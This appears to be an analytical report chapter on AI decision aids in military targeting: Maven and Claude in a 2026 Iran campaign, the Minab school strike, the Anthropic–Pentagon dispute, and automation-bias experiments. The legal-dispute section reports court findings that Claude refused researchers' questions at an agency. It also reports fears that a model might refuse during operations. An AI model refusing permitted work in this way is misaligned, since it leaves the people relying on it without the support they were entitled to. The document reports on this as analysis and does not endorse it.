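In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco start instead with slow planning processes and ask how software could help. They look for work that needs a lot of data, coordination and labour, preferably a step that delays the rest of the process. Their two cases are ammunition supply for Army artillery and the air tasking cycle. Neither of the tools they describe exists, so the benefits are forecasts.

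The first case follows from Maven's success with artillery. If a corps can find and approve targets much faster, its guns will run out of ammunition sooner. Units now report their stocks and expected needs for the next 72 hours, and these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Staff then check the numbers, write an order and arrange transport, largely by hand. Maven already holds the planned targets, so with data on stocks, trucks and roads, it could keep a draft order up to date and propose a delivery plan in minutes.

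In a hypothetical example, a battery has 200 rockets, plans to fire 120 a day, and is two days from its next delivery. It will run out eight hours before the trucks arrive. The commander could send the trucks earlier, give some targets to another battery, or drop them. By forecasting the shortage, a supply tool could therefore change which targets the corps attacks without ranking any of them. If the stock report was wrong and the battery had only 100 rockets, it would run out after 20 hours, and the commander would be relying on a false forecast.

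In the air tasking case, the largest gain would be the ability to change plans late. Staffs close the target list 36 hours before the flying day begins. Adding a mission after that means taking aircraft from another, which may change the escorts and refuelling for several more. People can rarely work through these changes in time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect scheduling software to do this in minutes, and they think a complete allocation, including human review, might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18.

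One proposal gives language models a small part in air planning. A model could help write the special instructions that accompany the air tasking order, or prepare versions of documents that can be shared with allies. Under this proposal, experienced people should still choose the weapons and plan the individual missions. Limiting the model this way makes errors easier to catch, although a secret left in an ally's copy could still do serious harm.

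Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also set conditions for adopting such tools: engineers should work alongside the staff who will use the software, users should be trained and certified, and testing should continue after delivery. They warn that officers may stop cross-checking information if they believe the software has already done it. They recommend putting the tools into command centres during real operations. That would give developers realistic feedback, but an untested schedule could put crews at risk. Running the tools beside the existing process first, as MITRE's researchers proposed for KBS in 1982, seems safer.

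They identify access to data as the main obstacle. Individual units hold much of the data both tools would need, in their own file formats. TEMPLAR's developers had a similar problem in the 1980s. A better language model could help read the files, but only after the units agreed to share them.

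## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command used the Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the US part of the war. By then Maven included Claude, a language model from Anthropic.

Officials have described Maven's role only in general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information quickly, while people decided what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also cites a Washington Post report from March that the military used Maven to generate and prioritise targets. Both accounts can be true, because a person can approve a target that software has proposed and ranked, but neither includes how often people changed Maven's list of targets.

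### The strike rate

HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict* cites Central Command for the figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An article carried by Newsmax cites CSIS for the later pace. The total for 38 days comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes him as crediting Maven with helping to strike that many targets.

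| Period | Targets struck | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| After three weeks | No total given | 300 to 500 |
| 38 days | 13,000 | About 342 |

These figures are roughly consistent with each other. If the first day is left out, the average is about 324 a day.

The high strike rates are not evidence of what the software did. HSToday compares the first day with the opening hours of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 14 years before Project Maven began. Israel struck about 429 targets a day during its first 35 days in Gaza in 2023, although the two militaries may count targets differently. For example, an airbase could count as one target or forty. Newsmax's article only assumes that Maven was central to the pace, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

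How much of the pace Maven could explain depends on how many targets planners had ready before the war. The Pentagon does not seem to have published that number. The table shows how much it matters, using invented numbers and assuming that US forces struck every target they had prepared:

| Targets ready before the war | Targets added during the war | Added per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 11,000 | 289 |
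| 6,000 | 7,000 | 184 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 79 |

Staffs would have needed to produce new targets at almost three times the rate Israel's former chief of staff claimed for the Gospel in 2021 (top row), or at less than that rate (bottom row).

At least some of the targets had been identified before the war. On the first day, American missiles hit a school in the southern city of Minab, on a site that US databases had listed as a military installation for years. HSToday also describes months of surveillance and target development before the war, though in connection with Israel's strikes on Iranian leaders.

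Maven could have played an important role even if planners had a large stock of prepared targets, because they could have used it to build that stock. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* attributes the most specific claim about this to people familiar with a Pentagon review of the Minab strike. They said that in earlier conflicts staff could take hours to prepare proposed target lists and check that each target fitted the operation's objectives, but that before the attack on Iran staff did much of this in minutes with Maven's help.

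If so, Maven affected the link between targets and campaign objectives, which planners had tried to record with ACPT in the 1990s. But the claim includes neither the number of lists nor an error rate. A check can take minutes because software has already gathered the evidence, or because people have stopped looking at it closely.

The supply of aircraft and munitions also limits the number of strikes, however fast a staff works. Stanley himself asked whether American supply chains could support that kind of campaign for months or years.

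### The school at Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, reports that 123 children were killed. A UN-backed fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead, and Iran has said 168 children died. The Trump administration initially tried to blame Iranian forces, but weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have.

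The Pentagon investigated the strike but has not released its full findings. Most of what is known comes from officials who described the findings anonymously to Bloomberg. They said the school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Walls and separate entrances later divided it from the military area, and satellite images showed a playground. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* explains that the analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility.

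The officials described a series of preventable mistakes, with no single decisive one. The right-hand column below is an inference from their account.

| Reported failure | Maven's part in it |
|---|---|
| The targeting database listed the site as military | Maven worked with the wrong record but had not created it |
| The analyst's note was in an unconnected system | None reported |
| An order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets | Perhaps indirect, if faster target lists made the order seem practical |
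| Nobody from the civilian-harm teams, which the Pentagon had cut, reviewed the site | None reported |
| Some staff relied on Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence | Direct |

Relying on Maven for a warning it did not give looks like an error of omission. Whether it was automation bias depends on what other evidence the staff had. The playground was visible in satellite images, but it is unclear from the officials' account whether anyone preparing the strike looked at a recent one.

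A staff without Maven would have started from the same wrong record. Someone with hours instead of minutes might have checked a new image and found the school, but the record had already been wrong for years without anyone correcting it.

Palantir said that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Both this and the officials' account could be true if the software worked as designed but some staff thought it did more. In that case, the fault lay partly in how the military had trained them and what it had told them about the system.

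After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already found some anomalies, so the Minab record was probably not the only doubtful one. The function should catch some mistakes, but staff now have more reason to expect a warning and could be less likely to notice an error it misses.

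Nobody has disclosed whether Maven proposed or ranked the school site, how long anyone examined it, or whether Claude processed any of the intelligence. The New Indian Express notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike.

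The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and Lamerd. The Lamerd strike scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people. The White House rejected the criticism and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. None of these accounts attributes the Lamerd strike to AI or outdated data.

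### What Claude did in Maven

Claude let Maven's users question the system in ordinary language. The BBC's sources described Claude as critical for sorting large amounts of information. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of the BBC's report, adds that analysts used Maven to review satellite images and drone footage, and that the data then went to Claude and other language models. The models helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

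According to McNamee's summary in the news site Capital Brief, the Washington Post's sources said that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, provided real-time targeting and target prioritisation in Iran. Claude's exact role is classified. It could have ranked the targets itself, or only summarised the records while other software ranked them. Scientific American describes Claude as summarising information for the Pentagon and points out that it "can't pull a trigger".

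A summary can still influence a decision. In a hypothetical case, two reports link a warehouse to missile parts, and a third shows that a food company bought it last year. A one-page summary that leaves out the third report makes the strike look much safer than the full file does. A commander who approves the strike has exercised judgment, but only on the evidence in the summary. Human staff officers leave things out too, so measuring Claude's effect would require comparing its summaries with theirs on the same files. No such comparison from the war seems to be public.

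### The dispute over limits

Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026), the Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI in those ways but required companies to allow use for "all lawful purposes". It gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

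Anthropic did not agree. On the eve of the war, President Trump ordered the government to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a national security risk. Its military contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for removing Claude and, according to Tangermann's *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It*, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. Anthropic called the designation "unprecedented and unlawful" and sued.

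Both sides had a serious argument. A headquarters can't easily depend on a supplier that might object during an operation, and a company may reasonably want a written limit on uses its customer says it doesn't intend, because intentions can change. But neither limit would have stopped Claude from summarising intelligence or ranking targets for a person to approve, which is how press reports describe its use in Iran.

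The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts disagreed about the designations. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the designation under a law on sabotage by an adversary. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

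The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers risks from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under that law.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations. It did not require proof of bad intent, though the dissenting judge would have. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later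 resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse thought the full court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

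### Replacing Claude during the war

In mid-March Stanley said it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). But on 20 March a colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

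Accounts of when the rest of the military stopped using Anthropic's models are hard to reconcile. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that the wider move was about 90% complete. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

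The BBC's sources said in early October that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran (reproduced in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Claude may have been removed from Maven by then and kept in other tools, but the sources also described it as embedded in Maven, and one analyst cited this to explain the delay. The Pentagon has since said it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (also quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

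Michael said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either, but he gave no measure of accuracy. The change of models was a good opportunity to test how much a model influences target selection. Staff could have given Claude and its replacement the same intelligence on the same hundred targets and compared the rankings. If their top forty had differed, the choice of supplier would have affected which targets a headquarters struck first. The Pentagon has not published such a test.

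### Maven becomes a permanent programme

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, an established program with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. The Pentagon had raised the ceiling on the Maven contract to more than $1 billion in 2025.

James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September that the number of Maven users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. He attributed the growth to the war and said the Pentagon was extending Maven to every command and to the National Guard Bureau. Harper, who reports his remarks, does not break the total down by job, so it could include both people who plan strikes and people who only look at a map.

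Staff may also use AI because they are ordered to. An official with access to GenAI.mil, a separate Pentagon platform for language models, told Vincent that staff could not submit a work product unless they had run it through AI at least once, a rule meant partly to make them learn. Under such a rule, everyone becomes a user, whether or not the software changes their work.

Intelligence agencies also plan to produce reports entirely by machine, which would be faster and would cover places that no analyst has time to study. An analyst could at least have compared Claude's one-page summaries with the files before passing them on, but the first person to read a fully machine-generated report might be the commander who acts on it, who would probably not have the file.

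### What US rules require

The main American rule on human judgment is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Most new weapons of this kind need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

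A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected, and normally does not need that special approval. The directive recognises that such a weapon may find, prioritise or point out targets for a person to select, so it touches on recommendations inside a weapon system. But Maven is a planning platform, and the directive does not set a minimum time for reviewing a nomination, a limit on the age of the imagery, or a standard for how software should display uncertainty.

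Based on public information, the strike at Minab would probably have satisfied the directive, because people chose the target and the missiles flew to it. The failures were in the evidence those people had and how carefully they checked it.

The law of war applies to those failures because it requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military, whether they use paper or software. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, also cover decision aids, but their requirements are broad, such as reliability and traceability.

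Congress has mostly asked for information about weapons. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports on lethal autonomous weapons. The 2025 act also states a policy of keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of these provisions sets a standard for software that ranks conventional targets.

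Some limits come from suppliers' contracts instead. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and "high-stakes automated decisions". The first two closely resemble the limits Anthropic had demanded, so their content alone can't explain why the Pentagon broke with Anthropic and signed with OpenAI. The exact wording, and who decides when a use violates it, may have mattered more.

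The ban on automated decisions comes closest to covering decision aids, but it might not apply to a ranked list that an officer approves in ten seconds. OpenAI also supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. A law that only required a person to approve each strike would not have changed the outcome at Minab, but one that required a recent image and a civilian-harm review for every target might have.

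## Experiments on how people use machine recommendations

An inquiry into a single strike, such as the one at Minab, can show that people relied on software, but not how common such reliance is. Experimenters can measure reliance by choosing when the machine's recommendations will be wrong.

A headquarters could count how many recommendations its staff accept, but that number can't reveal over-reliance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two staffs each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct:

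| | Staff A | Staff B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 78 | 64 |
| Correct advice rejected | 2 | 16 |
| Incorrect advice accepted | 2 | 16 |
| Incorrect advice rejected | 18 | 4 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Advice handled correctly | 96 | 68 |

Staff A catches nearly all the bad advice. Staff B accepts 80% of both the good and the bad advice, so its choices are no better than random. It relies on the program too much when the advice is bad and too little when it is good. Because most of the advice is good, telling staff B to reject more would lead to more mistakes if it kept choosing at random. At a 60% acceptance rate, it would handle only 56 recommendations correctly.

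### Simulated cockpits

Much of the early research on automation bias took place in aviation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a trial in which pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire, yet virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. Some may have thought a shutdown was safer than ignoring a possible fire, so the result is only moderate evidence of bias.

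Skitka's *Automation* reports a laboratory experiment for NASA that included an unaided group. Eighty students did a simplified version of a pilot's work. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had a program that announced these events and told them what to press. Skitka warned this half that the program could fail but the gauges and the map were always right.

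Each student faced 100 events. The program failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The averages were:

| | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | No instructions |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
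| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first row probably overstates how well the unaided students did, because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, even if the student pressed the wrong button. But the same rule applied to both groups, so the difference between them is still strong evidence that the program made people less watchful.

The program helped overall because it was usually right. It raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on the events it handled properly and lowered it by about 52 points on the events it got wrong (the totals imply that unaided students got nearly all of the latter right). If people behaved the same way, the program would stop improving overall accuracy once it failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which may be acceptable for monitoring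 gauges but not for choosing targets.

### Redirecting a Tomahawk missile

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, and when a new target appeared, someone would have to decide quickly which one to send. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend which one.

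The participants were 64 engineering students at the University of Virginia who had about an hour and a half of training. They worked from a printed table that listed the missiles, their assigned targets and the time left to redirect each missile. Every student solved one problem with the table alone and another with added symbols that ranked the three missiles available for a new target. The ranking was wrong for half of the students because they had received intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account.

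Students decided faster with the ranking, but it made no significant difference to their accuracy overall. Those who saw a wrong ranking made significantly more mistakes than those who saw a correct one. Cummings and Guerlain show the number of mistakes only in a bar chart and do not state the error rates.

This is weaker evidence of automation bias than Skitka's experiment, because the significant difference was between wrong and correct recommendations, not between wrong recommendations and none. The students with the wrong ranking also had an extra piece of intelligence to consider, which may have made their problem harder with or without the symbols. The statistical test was meant for paired answers from the same person, but each student seems to have seen only one kind of recommendation.

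The result nevertheless led Cummings and Guerlain to leave the recommendations out of their next prototype. The computer would still find every missile that could reach the target, because searching through 128 missiles would overwhelm an operator, but the operator would choose among those it found unaided. If the computer wrongly excluded a missile, the operator would still have found the error hard to notice.

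A 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with accurate advice did better than pilots with no advice, and pilots with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that any aid that is not perfectly reliable should display information rather than tell people what to do. That standard seems too strict for a cockpit aid, given that the students in Skitka's experiment benefited from a program that failed 12% of the time. It is easier to defend for a weapon, where one wrong choice can kill people.

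### Nine countries and West Point

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. Using the same method as Kahn and colleagues, the researchers let participants change their answers after seeing advice. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers randomly varied whether it was right or wrong.

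Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge of AI and experience using it. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while people who know more recognise its limits.

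A low rate of switching could also mean that people were ignoring good advice, though there is some evidence against this. Among participants who had done badly in practice rounds, those with little background in AI were right about half the time when they switched after AI advice, and those with the most background were right nearly 70% of the time. But few participants had that much background, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

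For their 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. (The paper also gives rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are lower because they include trials with correct advice in the total.)

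Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The statistical model still finds a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but it can't adjust for everything else that separates the groups, including the three years between the two surveys.

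The cadets were also not yet officers. Earlier experiments with serving officers, such as the 1989 display experiment with eight targeteers and the CADET tests, were much smaller. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but Weasel had already been tested on members of the armed forces.

### What people say and what they do

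Cadets and civilians had almost the same average score for trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. In the statistical model, participants' beliefs about AI did not significantly predict whether they would follow wrong advice.

The question that separated the groups most usefully was whether AI is more accurate than people. Among civilians, agreement exceeded disagreement by 26.6 percentage points. Among cadets, disagreement led by 6.9 points, even though they were more excited about AI in general. Asking officers whether they trust AI is therefore a poor way to predict what they will do with a particular recommendation.

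Kahn and colleagues also cite work by Paul Lushenko, including a study of cadets' attitudes co-written with Robert Sparrow and a 2025 experiment on trust in AI in the US military. According to their summary, some military participants trusted AI in theory but took a conservative view of its appropriate use and oversight. These findings help show what soldiers would accept, but they do not measure how often they would catch a wrong recommendation.

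The students in Skitka's experiment doubted the program but still followed most of its wrong instructions. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Their doubts did make some difference, since students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer mistakes.

People's later accounts of how they reached a decision can be wrong. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that they were likely to remember seeing evidence that had not been there. An officer who sincerely reports checking a target against other intelligence could be making the same mistake.

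### Rejecting good advice

Horowitz and Kahn found a sign of algorithm aversion among the participants who had done best during practice. These participants changed their answers about 24% of the time after advice from an extensively tested human analyst, but only about 20% of the time after advice from an extensively tested AI. The two sources were equally accurate and their descriptions were otherwise identical, so the difference probably reflects a small preference for human advice. That preference did not hold for everyone. When the analyst or AI was still in testing, participants as a whole were more likely to follow the AI than the analyst.

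The problem seems much larger in the cadet study. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians did so in 45.1%. They conclude that people were far more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice.

Those percentages are hard to interpret because they seem to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed. The researchers write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, would have produced about 524 trials with AI advice. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it would have contradicted the first answer in only about half of them, yet the published table covers 516 cadet trials. If the table does include agreements, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received correct advice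 and kept his answer would count as having rejected the advice.

This would inflate the number of rejections, perhaps by a lot. Cadets may still have often rejected correct advice that differed from their own answers, but the rate cannot be calculated from the published totals. Even true rejections might not come from distrust of AI, since Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have been confident in their first answer.

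In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgment and to a lesser extent because they underestimated the AI. If officers behave the same way, showing them their own mistakes might help more than showing them statistics about a program's accuracy.

Rejecting a correct recommendation about a target can be as deadly as following a wrong one. Maven now warns officers about doubtful targets, but the warnings protect nobody if officers dismiss the correct ones. Under-reliance may also be harder to detect than over-reliance, because staff who reject a valid nomination and never attack the target may never find out that the program was right.

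### Testing the remedies

Two obvious remedies are telling people to check the machine and having a second person watch. Skitka tested both with 144 students, who did the cockpit task alone or in pairs. The program again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Some students were told that they could check its instructions, and others were told that they had to. A third group was also told about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. Half the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

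| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Told about automation bias and that they must check | 2.59 |

Only the training about automation bias significantly reduced how often students followed wrong instructions, and students who received it still followed 43% of them. The word "Verify" had no effect, and pairs did no better than individuals. None of the remedies reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in their journal article on crews.

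The students performed the task soon after the training, so the benefit may fade. The test of adding a second person was also rather weak, because the second student had multiplication problems to solve and could not press the buttons. An officer whose only job was to review targets might do better. But requiring a second signature seems unlikely to help much if both people look at the same screen and rely on its warnings.

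Another common proposal is to make people answerable for their decisions. Mosier and colleagues told pilots they would have to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely both to feel responsible and to check.

The evidence that explanations help people use machine recommendations is mixed. In the 1989 display experiment, a summary of how the tool worked did not significantly improve targeteers' understanding of its recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. According to the review, the most effective designs get people to check the output independently. This finding is hard to reconcile with Skitka's results unless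 the design forces the check, for example by requiring a targeteer to enter the date of the latest image before the program accepts a nomination.

In the cadet experiment, the researchers told cadets that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing" or was "still undergoing testing". Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets' response was reasonable, since testing should make a system more reliable. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice independently of the description, so the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate.

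Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, so a high confidence score would do the most harm when the program was wrong. They propose letting the AI decide the cases where it is confident and leaving uncertain ones to people, who would see its full prediction. That may suit fact-checking, but in targeting it would remove the human judgment the ICRC considers legally necessary, and no one would check the program's confident decisions for mistakes.

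It is unclear whether having people commit to an answer before they see the advice helps them reject wrong recommendations. Participants in the aircraft experiment did this, and they followed far fewer wrong recommendations than Skitka's students, who saw the program's instruction straight away. But the tasks were too different for the comparison to prove much, and neither experiment varied the order. Answering first did not seem to help in the Weasel test. It also takes time, and people may stick to a bad first answer.

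A machine that shows several options still influences the choice if it marks one as the best. Students in Cummings and Guerlain's experiment saw three ranked missiles and made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong. Smith, McCoy and colleagues tested a task closer to military planning in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*. Thirty airline pilots used three versions of a program for changing a flight plan, and one version led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change, so a result for one version of a decision aid may not hold for another. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also concludes from Airbus and Boeing that an interface can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users.

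### The Patriot cases

In two incidents in 2003, US Patriot air defence missiles hit friendly aircraft and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and became worse because of an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

These cases, often cited as examples of automation bias, are weak evidence about planning. A missile crew may have only seconds to decide whether an approaching object threatens their lives, while a planning staff usually has hours or days and can ask for another image or opinion. The incidents are also well known because they ended in deaths, and they don't show how often crews correctly followed or overrode the system, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. The USS Vincennes case has the same limits as evidence of the opposite failing, trusting the system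 too little.

The crews may also have been following their organisation's practice more than their own judgment. Kahn and colleagues argue generally that if procedures tell people to trust a system more than it deserves, the organisation is at fault, not a biased operator. The 20-second reviews that Israeli officers reported could have had the same cause.

### Conditions a laboratory leaves out

None of these experiments included real differences in rank. Skitka assigned students the roles of pilot and co-pilot at random, so neither had any real authority over the other. A captain may hesitate to reject a target that a general wants struck, or a recommendation from a system the general has championed. Observing officers of different ranks as they review the same target nominations would show whether deference to rank affects their decisions more than their opinion of the software does.

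Participants also had little time to become tired. Skitka's first group of students worked for a little over an hour, excluding practice and breaks, and the cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes. Staff in a long air campaign may review targets day after day with little sleep.

The cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course grade for taking part, and no lives depended on their choices. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) identifies accountability as a particular problem for military decision aids. Officers responsible for real decisions could check a machine's recommendations more carefully, or they could be reluctant to overrule it because they would be blamed if it turned out to be right.

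Repeated use probably makes the biggest difference. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Skitka's students saw a failure in about one event in eight. An officer who reviews 50 recommendations a day from a program that is wrong once in a thousand would get little practice at catching errors, because one would appear only about every 20 days. But officers could also learn over months of use where a program tends to fail, as did the operators who switched off some of Maven's detectors. A headquarters could find out which effect is stronger by adding known false recommendations to an exercise lasting several weeks and comparing how many its staff caught in the first and last weeks.
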